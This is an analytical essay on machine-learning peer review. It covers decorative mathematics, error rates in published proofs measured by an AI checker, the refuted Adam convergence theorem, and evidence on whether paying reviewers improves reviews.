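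Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, replied that peer review causes many of these problems. Reviewers often complain that an experimental paper has no theory, and authors respond by adding useless mathematics. In remarks quoted in Synced's *NIPS 2018 Paper Reviews In; Researchers Unimpressed* (2018), which uses the earlier name of NeurIPS, Goodfellow said that this mathematics passes the test of "I skimmed and saw a scary equation or pretentious theorem name". If he is right, an author gets most of the benefit of a theorem whether or not it is correct or relevant.

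Lipton, Steinhardt and Goodfellow were experienced authors, but they were giving opinions, and Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculation. The best-known experiment comes from outside machine learning. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts with an equation that made no sense in context, and participants tended to judge that research to be of higher quality.

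Eriksson reports that the effect did not appear among participants with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Most machine learning reviewers belong to that group, so the experiment does not directly support Goodfellow's claim. It does not refute the claim either, because a plausible theorem with ten pages of proof is harder for a trained reader to dismiss than a stray equation in an abstract.

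Data from ICLR show a weak association between equations and success. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) studied 8,624 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and found that those with more tables and equations received higher contribution scores. *PaperScorer* (2026), a system for predicting acceptance, gives the density of mathematical notation a small positive weight for ICLR. But better papers may simply contain more equations, and some research areas use more than others. Nobody appears to have published a direct test for machine learning, in which reviewers would receive the same submission with and without an irrelevant theorem.

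Careless reviewing could also reduce the effort that authors waste on appearances. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models authors who put effort into polish that brings no overall gain, because the number of accepted papers is fixed. It assumes that polish sways only attentive reviewers, so when more reviewers shirk, authors polish less and are better off. But if equations work best on people who skim, as Goodfellow's remark suggests, authors will add more of them as reviewers become less careful.

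### Lack of motive or too many papers?

Some researchers blame the number of papers and the shortage of experts more than the lack of rewards. Kim, Lee and Lee want to reward reviewers, but they call the surge in submissions "undoubtedly the main reason" for worse reviews. They add that about 17% of the most common research keywords at a major AI conference change each year, so even specialists struggle to keep up. They argue that no change to the reviewing process can fully make up for this.

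The limit on each reviewer's load adds to the shortage of expertise. *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) points out that once all the experts on a topic have been assigned their maximum, typically six papers, the conference must use reviewers who know less about it. Peng and colleagues describe ICLR 2020 reviews as short as 17 words, many from reviewers who recommended rejection while admitting that they did not know the subject. These reviewers would not have learned the subject in four weeks even with more pay or recognition.

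Mathematical journals are also evidence against explaining the lack of careful checking by motive alone, since their referees are slower and more thorough even though they too are usually unpaid and anonymous. A journal editor typically asks one or two specialists, who may refuse and who will probably hear from the same editor again. An author drafted as a conference reviewer cannot refuse so easily and may write a short review instead. Journal referees therefore have more time and expertise, fewer fellow referees to rely on, and more reason to care what the editor thinks.

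Growth in submissions alone cannot explain why reviewers skip careful checking, because the problem is older than the surge. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, but its committees disagreed about as often. ICLR reviewers were also no more likely to admit to skipping the details as that conference grew. Neither finding measures how many proofs reviewers read, and experts may have been scarce all along.

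Overwork and indifference are hard to tell apart in the 2014 data. Reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, more generous and less confident than the rest, and either cause would produce this pattern.

Incentives also partly explain the number of submissions. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) observe that every scientist wants better reviews, but no single author can reduce the total reviewing burden by submitting less. Noisy decisions may add to that burden. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman describes a "review death spiral", in which less reliable reviewing encourages people to submit sloppy papers because they might get lucky.

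In the volunteer's dilemma, a larger load and less expertise raise *c*, while weak rewards and anonymity lower *b*. Either change makes checking rarer, so knowing that many reviewers do not check is not enough to tell which one is responsible. To test this, a conference could randomly give some reviewers two papers instead of five, and tell others, with a normal load, that the area chair will ask them to explain a particular step of the proof. It could then include papers with known errors in their proofs, with the authors' consent, and count how many of the errors each group found.

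If the reviewers with two papers found many more errors, time would be the main constraint. If the reviewers who expected a question found many more, they had the time to check but lacked a reason to use it. The organizers would also need to compare specialists with other reviewers in each group, because a student who cannot follow the proof will miss the error in either group.

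## How much of the mathematics in accepted papers is wrong?

Nobody knows what share of accepted machine learning papers contain a broken proof. In the closest measurement, an AI checker flagged an average of about 2.5 mathematical mistakes per paper. Most are probably slips that don't invalidate the results, but some published theorems are false, including one in a paper with nearly 250,000 citations.

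### An automatic audit of 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) built the checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One copy of the model reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in a derivation, or text that contradicts a table. Another copy rechecks the list, removes false alarms, and marks a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter how readers interpret the result, or confuse readers in a way that is not obvious. A smaller model sorts the mistakes into categories. The instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as novelty and experimental design.

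Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, sampled at random and spread evenly over the years. The papers came from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year. The checker flagged at least one mistake in all but 19 of them.

| Venue | Years | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
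|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% |

Overall, the papers averaged 4.66 mistakes each. Of these, 54% were in mathematics and formulas, 31% in text, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references.

The average number of mistakes the checker flagged per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 in TMLR's first two years to 5.5 in 2025. Part of the NeurIPS increase could come from longer files, because NeurIPS only began requiring appendices in the same file as the main text in 2024. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the number of flagged mistakes still rose.

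The checker could also create an apparent trend. It used GPT-5 without a search tool, so it may wrongly flag statements about models and datasets too new to appear in GPT-5's training data. Bianchi and colleagues did not test its accuracy separately for each year.

### From flagged mistakes to real ones

Precision is the share of flagged mistakes that are real, and recall is the share of real mistakes that the checker flags. Estimating the true number of mistakes requires both.

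To measure the checker's precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 flagged mistakes, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, so the checker flagged a correct convergence rate as wrong.

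To measure recall, the researchers made three copies of each of five of their own published papers and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of the mistakes and 66.7% of the mathematical ones.

The number of real mistakes in the average paper is then

flagged × precision ÷ recall = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

The same calculation for mathematical mistakes gives about 3.1, assuming that the checker is as precise on mathematics as on everything else.

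Neither measurement used representative papers. All 60 papers in the precision test had a potentially substantive flag, but only about 27% of the full sample did, so nobody verified the flags in the other 73%. Precision may be lower there, because if a checker raises the same number of false alarms on every paper, they make up a larger share of its flags on papers with fewer real errors. The 60 papers had 53 false alarms, or 0.9 each. If every paper had that many, about 3.8 of the average paper's 4.66 flags would be real, and the estimate would fall only from 6.5 to 6.3.

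Recall is less certain because the estimate is based on only 90 planted mistakes in five papers. It could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would mean between 5.5 and 7.8 mistakes per paper. Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones, because altering a correct formula usually makes it contradict the rest of the paper, while an author who has misunderstood something tends to be wrong consistently.

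Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information from a paper instead of changing it. Omitting an assumption of a theorem is the same type of mistake. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that a test made from real errors, in 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later posted corrections, was very challenging for AI systems. If Bianchi and colleagues' checker catches only 30% of natural mistakes, the average paper has about 13 of them.

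The number of papers with a serious mistake is even harder to estimate. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human annotators marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The annotators downgraded 14 that the checker had marked as serious and upgraded 24 that it had marked as minor. The true share of papers with a serious mistake could therefore be higher or lower than the 27% that received a potentially substantive flag. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about these counts, partly because the annotators also disagreed with each other.

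### Slips and broken proofs

These figures count a typo in an equation and a false theorem as one mistake each. The checker's proposed corrections suggest that small slips are more common than serious errors. Annotators judged the correction right and sufficient for 157 of the 240 confirmed mistakes (65%), and a mistake that takes a line or two to repair seldom threatens a result.

The "potentially substantive" label also covers mistakes other than broken proofs, such as an ICLR 2018 paper's claim that a dataset of about 0.3 million word pairs had 30 million.

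*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026), which introduces software that checks the proofs in statistics papers, classifies errors more finely. It distinguishes false conclusions, failed arguments for conclusions that may still be true, and steps that need an unstated assumption. Bianchi and colleagues' examples vary in the same way.

| Paper | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning, ICLR 2024 | The authors left out an absolute value and wrote "equals" where they needed "at most" | The proof works once corrected |
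| Few-shot learning, ICLR 2022 | They replaced the logarithm of an integral with the integral of a logarithm | The derivation does not justify the method's main objective |
| Collaborative filtering, NeurIPS 2023 | They assumed that multiplying two positive semidefinite matrices always gives another | The claim is false in general |
| Optimal control, ICLR 2020 | They used a probability density that does not exist | Three of the four main theoretical results lose their proof |

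The optimal control paper compared a policy that always picks one particular action with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Its proof bounded the ratio of the two probability densities by a constant. But the first policy puts all its probability on a single point, so it has no density and the ratio is undefined.

### A false theorem about graph networks

One of the mistakes is a theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks, and it has a simple counterexample. These networks process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Each node starts with a number or list of numbers, called its features. Each layer of the network computes new features for a node from its old ones and those of its parents, the nodes with links pointing to it. At the end, a pooling function *R* combines the features from every layer, for all the nodes with no outgoing links, into one description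 of the graph.

The paper stated that the network gives different descriptions to different graphs as long as its component functions are injective, meaning they never give the same output for two different inputs. The proof started with two graphs that had the same description. Since *R* is injective, the paper concluded that the two graphs must have the same final nodes with the same features in every layer.

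That step fails because *R* receives an unordered collection of values that aren't labeled by node or layer. The checker flagged the step, and a human annotator then built a counterexample. It uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, and a single layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The layer is injective because no two inputs share an output.

| | First node, before and after | Second node, before and after | Values given to *R* |
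|---|---|---|---|
| Graph A | 0 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Graph B | 1 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The graphs start with different features, but *R* receives the same four values from both, so it must give both the same output. The theorem is therefore false. Keeping each node's values together in order would prevent this particular collision, because *R* would then receive the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) from A and the pairs (1, 0) and (3, 2) from B.

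A reviewer could have found the problem without reading the appendix by testing the theorem on the smallest graphs. Experts are supposed to use quick tests like this in place of a full reading.

### The proof that Adam converges

The best-known false theorem in the field concerns Adam, the most widely used method for training neural networks, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published at ICLR in 2015. Training adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its error. At step *t*, Adam computes the slope *g* of the error for each parameter *x*, and updates a running average *m* of the slopes and another, *v*, of their squares:

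*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − αₜ*m*ₜ/√*v*ₜ

The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. In the theory, the step size αₜ shrinks over time.

Kingma and Ba analyzed a setting in which Adam meets a series of convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss functions *f*ₜ and must choose each *x*ₜ before seeing *f*ₜ. They measured its performance by regret, which is Adam's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed *x*. Corollary 4.2 of their paper states that the average regret per step shrinks to zero, so in the long run Adam's average loss would match that of the best fixed *x*.

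*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) disproved this with a one-parameter problem. The parameter *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the costs repeat in a cycle of *Cx*, −*x* and −*x*, where *C* is greater than 2. Over one cycle the costs add up to (*C* − 2)*x*, so the best fixed choice is *x* = −1. The counterexample uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + *C*²).

If *C* is 3, β₂ is 0.1. The table shows one cycle after *v* has settled into a repeating pattern, with moves measured in units of the step size. For comparison, it includes gradient descent, an older method that moves in proportion to the slope.

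| Cost | Slope | *v* | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −*x* | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −*x* | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Whole cycle | | | +0.68 | −1 |

Gradient descent moves toward the best point, −1, but Adam moves toward the worst, +1. The steep slope raises *v* immediately, which cuts the resulting step to about a third. By the next step, most of that increase in *v* is gone, so the two gentle slopes produce almost full steps. Together these outweigh the step from the steep slope. The step size shrinks slowly enough that Adam can still move any distance, and it ends up at +1. From then on, its loss in every cycle is at least 2*C* − 4 higher than that of the best fixed choice. With *C* = 3, the average regret never falls below two thirds per step.

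The 2015 proof relied on Adam's effective step size, αₜ/√*v*ₜ, never growing. In the example, √*v* drops from 2.86 to 1.31 after the steep slope, so the effective step more than doubles. Kingma and Ba let β₁ shrink over time in their proof, but this does not help because the problem comes from β₂.

A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the typical 0.999. Reddi and colleagues also proved that counterexamples exist for every pair of settings with β₁ below √β₂, which covers the usual ones, although the cycle then has to be longer. In an experiment with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, they used a loss of 1010*x* once every 101 steps and −10*x* the rest of the time, and Adam again went to +1. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows that the three-step cycle with *C* slightly above 2 is a counterexample for Adam at all values of β₁ and β₂, and for several related methods, including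 AdamW and Muon.

These counterexamples disprove the theorem, which was stated for any sequence of convex costs with bounded slopes. They are weaker evidence against Adam itself, because they tailor the costs to the settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) makes this point about the 2018 result, in which the length of the cycle depends on β₁ and β₂. In practice, users tune the settings to the problem, and for a fixed problem there are settings with which Adam converges.

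### Audits by people

Bianchi and colleagues used people only to confirm what the checker had flagged. Nobody appears to have taken a random sample of accepted machine learning papers and had specialists check every proof.

The nearest thing in the field to an error rate for mathematics comes from an audit of numerical results. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo et al., 2019) examined 49 papers on predicting software defects, which reported 2,456 experimental results. It checked for simple arithmetical and statistical errors and found them in 22 papers (45%). Some of the errors were trivial, such as a miscopied number.

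In statistics, She and Wang used LLMs to translate three published papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. They chose papers with published corrections and hid the corrections from the software. It found the published error in each paper, along with further problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand. Because the papers were chosen for their known errors, they cannot show how common errors are, but they suggest that a paper with one known error often has others. One of the papers presented a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem whose conditions did not hold for all the cases the corollary covered. The correction appeared seven years later.

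Some published theorems in pure mathematics are also misstated, even though refereeing there is slower. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates theorems from 50 papers in one of the most prestigious mathematics journals into a formal language. In seven papers, the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would supply them without noticing.

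This finding makes it risky to treat every false statement as a failure of reviewing. A strict checker would report a false theorem in 14% of these papers, although few mathematicians would call the results wrong. No comparable rate exists for statistics or machine learning. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) examines five arguments whose conclusions are true but whose usual proofs omit conditions, and leaves a count across the literature to future work.

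A direct audit of 100 randomly chosen papers with proofs would take specialists about 1,600 hours, at two days per paper. By comparison, ICML 2026's reviewers spent more than 270,000 hours, assuming three hours per review. If ten of the 100 papers had broken proofs, the true rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%, which is a wide range but better than the current guess.

### Do the errors do harm?

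The refutation did little to change how people used Adam. Heilman and Mohanty list four well-known language models, BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, that were trained with Adam or AdamW at settings for which the 2018 counterexamples exist. Reddi and colleagues had also proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest *v* so far, so the effective step can never grow. It has better guarantees, but Adam still seems to be more widely used. ICLR (2025) gave the 2015 paper its Test of Time award for its practical success, without mentioning the theorem or its refutation in the announcement.

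These facts support the view that the theorem was ornamental, an example of the mathiness that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, so even a correct proof would not have covered Adam's main use. People adopted the method because it worked on their problems, and it kept working after the proof was found to be wrong.

But the theorem had some practical importance. Reddi and colleagues started from reports that Adam and similar methods failed on some tasks, such as those with very many possible outputs. Anyone who trusted the 2015 proof would have looked for the cause elsewhere. In refuting the theorem, Reddi and colleagues identified a cause, the short memory of *v*, and helped to explain why a large β₂ works better in practice.

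A different mistake spread through copying. Reddi and colleagues modeled their proof for AMSGrad on Kingma and Ba's, and Tran and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that both proofs replaced a changing β₁ with its largest value in a sum, which is invalid because the terms can be negative. Tran and Phong found the same step in three other papers on related methods. Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof, with a larger constant in the guarantee, 12 days after Tran and Phong's paper appeared.

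Nobody had spotted the problem when ICLR reviewed the paper. One reviewer, whose report is preserved in a dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, wrote that they had checked most of the proofs and thought them correct, though they may not have checked this one. ICLR (2018) lists the paper as a best paper in its conference schedule. The episode shows that a careful reader can miss a wrong step, especially one that already appears in a famous paper.

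A wrong theorem does more harm when it is the paper's main contribution, because there is no working method that remains useful without it. For example, Vitaly Feldman's lower bound on memorization concerns how much accuracy a learning algorithm loses if it does not fit rare examples. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) gives a counterexample to one of Feldman's lemmas, which treats a probability based on the whole sample as equal to one based only on how often an example appears. The counterexample also disproves a main theorem and part of an extension, and it undermines a step in the proof of another theorem, but several intermediate calculations remain valid.

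That correction came out in October 2026, as did Perlaza (2026), *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, which withdraws a lemma about how well algorithms perform on new data. The original proof misapplied a known theorem, and its conclusion needs a condition that the lemma does not include.

No study seems to have counted how many papers rely on results like these, so their total effect is unknown. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, cites prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including an ICML 2023 Outstanding Paper that offered a convergence guarantee for a method that doesn't require users to choose a step size. An award draws other researchers to a result, and they may spend months extending it before they find a flaw. *Position* also notes that machine learning conferences had no official process for correcting papers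 after publication. A researcher who finds an error usually has to publish the correction separately, and readers of the original may never see it.

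## Would paying reviewers improve reviews?

Journals that paid reviewers got reviews sooner, and some got more of them, but editors saw little difference in quality. No trial so far seems to have measured whether paid reviewers check proofs. A conference could still pay reviewers for checking proofs if they show that they did so, roughly as the best-known proposal for machine learning recommends.

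### A thousand dollars a review

In mid-2018, three Google researchers, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko, searched hundreds of NeurIPS and ICLR reviews for good examples for a reviewer guide. They struggled to find a single review that was thorough on every count and had to use excerpts instead. In *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, they propose paying $1,000 for each excellent review. They estimate that a qualified expert needs at least four hours to read and verify a paper and write the review, and they value that time at $250 an hour, which they consider conservative for a machine learning consultant.

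Area chairs would grade each review against a rubric with seven points. To meet all of them, a reviewer has to:

1. establish relevant expertise
2. summarize the contribution in a way that demonstrates understanding
3. evaluate the writing
4. compare the paper with earlier work and judge its novelty
5. show, for each proof or formal claim, either that it is correct or where it fails
6. assess the design, baselines and statistical significance of each experiment
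7. judge how much the work matters to the field

The conference would pay only for reviews that clear a high bar, and area chairs could send weaker ones back for improvement.

The fifth point deals with unchecked mathematics. Under the rubric, a reviewer who followed a proof and found no errors would have evidence of that work, such as an explanation of why the hardest lemma holds or a test of the theorem on a small case.

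However, the flat fee pays less per hour for papers that take longer to review. If a specialist needs two days for a paper with long proofs, $1,000 comes to about $60 an hour, a quarter of the intended rate. Reviewers who care about the money would bid for papers without theorems. A fee that rose with the length of the proofs would remove this problem, but reviewers would then earn more when authors padded their proofs.

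At ten minutes per review, grading would also add about nine hours of work for the average ICML 2026 area chair, who received about 54 reviews. In ten minutes, an area chair can see that a reviewer commented on a proof, but can rarely tell whether the comment is right. Since 2018, LLMs have made it easy for reviewers to produce a plausible account of a proof they haven't read.

Paying per review encourages people to review more papers. Sculley and colleagues welcome this, and imagine some reviewers taking on 10 or 20. Someone who reads 20 papers on one topic can compare them and will probably need less time for each. The conference could also give its best experts more than six papers. But 20 reviews would earn $20,000, a large sum for a doctoral student, who could earn it fastest by reviewing carelessly. Preventing this would depend on area chairs being willing to refuse payment for poor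 reviews, possibly to a colleague.

### The cost in 2026

Sculley and colleagues estimated that paying reviewers for NeurIPS 2018 would have cost about $15 million, which implies about 15,000 reviews at $1,000 each. The table shows the same calculation for recent conferences.

| Conference | Reviews | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | About 15,000 | $15 million |
| ICLR 2026 | 76,139 | $76 million |
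| ICML 2026, main track | 90,822 | $91 million |
| ICLR 2027, if 55,972 submissions get three reviews each | About 168,000 | $168 million |

The last row uses the unofficial submission count. For ICML 2026, the cost would be $3,800 per paper reviewed, or nearly $14,000 per paper accepted. The conference would pay less if many reviews failed the rubric, but the budget shouldn't assume that, because the proposal is meant to improve reviews. At $250 a review, the total would be $23 million.

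Sculley and colleagues suggest several ways to raise the money, all of which looked easier in 2018. One is to charge people from industry around $5,000 to attend while keeping prices down for academics and students. ICML would have needed about 18,000 attendees at that price to cover its 2026 reviews, more people than are on its reviewer list. Companies could also avoid the charge by keeping their researchers at home, because ICML no longer requires authors to attend.

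Sponsors are another possible source of funding. They gave NeurIPS a little over $1.6 million at the time, and ten times that would cover less than a fifth of ICML's bill. Sculley and colleagues like this option least because people may suspect the conference of favouring its sponsors. The suspicion would be hard to dispel, since many of the companies rich enough to pay also submit papers.

Sculley and colleagues also propose a "co-pay", a fee for submitting a paper, which would discourage authors from sending unfinished work. A fee of $100 on each of ICML's 24,661 submissions would raise about $2.5 million, or $27 per review. Covering the full cost of paying reviewers would take a fee of nearly $4,000, which a company laboratory could afford but most students without a grant could not. They would let authors review papers instead of paying, which is close to the compulsory reviewing that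 conferences have since adopted.

A conference can also buy fewer reviews. In 2018, NeurIPS reviewers wrote more than 4,000 reviews of 1,366 papers that scored 4 or lower on average and were almost certain to be rejected. Sculley and colleagues recommend screening out such papers early. If ICML 2026 had rejected the weakest quarter of its papers after two reviews each, it would have saved about 11,000 reviews, or 12% of the bill. Rejecting them before any review would double the saving, but someone would have to read them to decide which to reject. Journals in biology and medicine employ professional editors for this, and machine learning conferences would have to hire some.

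*Ending the Peer Review Crisis* (Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna, 2026) argues that journal publishers should share their revenue with reviewers. Machine learning conferences have no comparable income because they put their proceedings online for free.

### What happened when journals paid

The main evidence comes from three journals and one laboratory.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly divided about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first group had six weeks to write a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks, and its referees received $100 if they met the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish their turnaround times.

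Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025), tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal offered invited reviewers $250 per review in alternate two-week periods and no payment in the others. It sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer.

Under its "Fast & Fair" scheme, *Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per manuscript, but it also signs contracts with them in advance and withholds the fee if a review is late or not good enough for the editor. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) describes a pilot of 20 manuscripts in the second half of 2024, handled by two of the journal's ten academic editors. All 20 received a first decision within seven working days. The journal then made the scheme its default for new submissions in 2025.

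*Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played a game that modeled peer review, with and without material rewards for the referees.

| Trial | Accepting the invitation | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Economics*, $100 for meeting the deadline | Little or no effect | Median review time 8 days shorter | Little or no effect |
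| *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | 53% with the offer, 48% without (could be chance) | Median 11 days with the offer, 12 without | Median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups |
| *Biology Open*, £220 if prompt and good enough | 67% in the scheme, 23% outside it | 5.5 working days to a first decision, against 37.7 | Fewer low-scoring reports |
| Laboratory game | Not tested | Not tested | Tended to fall |

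The *Biology Open* figures are for manuscripts submitted in 2025 and come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

In a trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, offering payment had more effect on whether reviewers finished a review than on whether they agreed to write one. Of the reviewers who accepted, 94% of those offered payment delivered a report, compared with 88% of the others. 50% of the paid invitations led to a review, against 42% of the unpaid ones. Each additional review was expensive because the journal also paid reviewers who would have worked for nothing. It spent $51,500 on 206 reviews and could have expected about 175 of them without paying, so the extra 31 cost roughly $1,600 each. The true cost could be much higher or lower, because the gain is uncertain. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference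 abstract about the same trial, estimates that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

*Biology Open*'s gain is much larger, but most of it may not come from the money. Its reviewers had signed a contract to review before any manuscript arrived, so they were more likely to agree than people invited by email with no prior commitment. The journal also did not assign manuscripts to the scheme at random. It left some out because no reviewer under contract had the right expertise, and finding reviewers for these may have been harder anyway.

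Conferences need less help recruiting reviewers because they already require most authors to supply one, but they do run short of reviewers near the deadline. If each of the 486 reviewers ICML added during its 2026 review period had written three reviews, paying them $250 per review would have cost about $365,000, a small fraction of the cost of paying every reviewer.

Journals often wait months for reviews, so getting one a week sooner matters to them. Conferences set one deadline for everyone and gain little from early reviews, although fewer late ones would help. Chetty and colleagues also found that a shorter deadline speeds up referees without payment, and conferences already set short deadlines. Much of what *Biology Open* achieved by contract, including reviewers who commit in advance and a fixed timetable, is ordinary practice at ICML.

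None of these studies measured whether reviewers caught errors. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* scored only 205 of the 333 reports, using a scale described in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025). A score of 75 means helpful comments of the kind most decent reviews contain. Only the top band, from 91 to 100, mentions vetting the data or rerunning the methods, and Maslove and Cotton expected very few reviews to reach it. Editors at *Biology Open* judged how useful each report was for their decision.

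In both cases, an editor would probably not notice that a reviewer had checked a calculation and found it correct. The scores could therefore stay the same even if paid reviewers checked more or fewer calculations.

In the annual editorial *Biology Open 2025*, Gorelick (2026) takes the journal's steady acceptance rate of 33% to 35% as proof that faster reviewing did not lower standards. This is weak evidence, because a journal can accept the same share of papers while missing more mistakes in them. Gorelick is more careful about the 15% rise in submissions, which he says could have other causes, such as the new public rubric or the decision to publish reviews.

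The laboratory result supports an old worry that people who review out of a sense of duty will do less once they are paid. Squazzoni and colleagues warn editors to be extremely careful for this reason. This effect has not appeared at the journals. After the payments ended, referees whom Chetty and colleagues had paid were no slower than referees who had worked to the same deadline unpaid, and they did not become slower at other journals either.

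I would expect field evidence to be the better guide here, because participants in a laboratory game have no professional duty to lose.

The journal trials were short, though, and the payments were small. Nobody seems to have studied what happens when a conference pays its reviewers for several years, or pays them one year and not the next.

Chetty and colleagues found that tenured professors responded less than other referees to cash and more to the prospect of having their turnaround times published. Students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the reviewing in machine learning, may respond more strongly to money.

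The post *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) argues that payment probably creates a sense of commitment but is unlikely to work on a large scale. A journal that pays can attract reviewers more easily if its rivals don't pay, but it would lose that advantage if they all did. The total hours experts spend reviewing would grow only if they gave up other work.

### Paying for the check

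The volunteer's dilemma described earlier suggests that the conditions attached to a payment matter more than its size. Reviewers would receive a flat payment for any completed review whether or not they check the mathematics, so it wouldn't change their incentive to check. It might still help by letting them set aside more time.

Now suppose the conference pays *p* only to reviewers who demonstrate a check. A reviewer who checks gets *b* − *c* + *p*, and the chance *q* that each of the *n* reviewers skips becomes

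*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = (*c* − *p*)/*b*.

If checking costs each of four reviewers half of what they gain from it, a payment that covers half the cost reduces the chance that nobody checks from 40% to 16%, and one that covers the full cost reduces it to zero. If checking a long appendix costs each reviewer twice what they gain, a payment has no effect until it exceeds *b*, which is half the cost. Small rewards may therefore do nothing for the papers with the longest proofs.

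Paying all four reviewers to check the same proof is wasteful. An area chair could instead name one specialist and pay only that person. If ICML's share of proof-based papers matches the 12% that Gan found at ICLR, about 2,900 of its 2026 papers would need a specialist. Two days of work at $250 an hour costs $4,000, so the total would be about $11.5 million, or $465 per submission. This is an eighth of the cost of paying for every review, but it would not cover the many theorems in papers that mainly report experiments.

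The conference would still need to verify that the specialist had done the work. The area chair could ask the specialist to explain a particular step. The conference could also pay a bonus for each error found that breaks a result. The average paper seems to contain several mathematical slips, so a bonus for every error would pay reviewers for finding typos.

A trial would be cheap by comparison. Suppose unpaid reviewers find a known error in a proof 20% of the time and paid reviewers find it 40% of the time. About 80 reviewers in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably, and paying one group $1,000 per reviewer would cost $80,000. A third group, paid a flat fee with no condition, would show whether the money or the condition matters.

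### What conferences give instead

Machine learning conferences mostly reward reviewers with free or cheaper registration. NeurIPS reserved places for its top 1,000 reviewers in 2018, when tickets sold out within minutes. Kim and colleagues report that ICML planned to reward the top 10% of its reviewers in 2024, then cut the number for lack of money. They consider cash ideal in principle but think its practical and ethical risks outweigh its benefits. They also cite a survey in which journal reviewers rated rewards such as free subscriptions and waived publication charges as the best motivation to keep reviewing.

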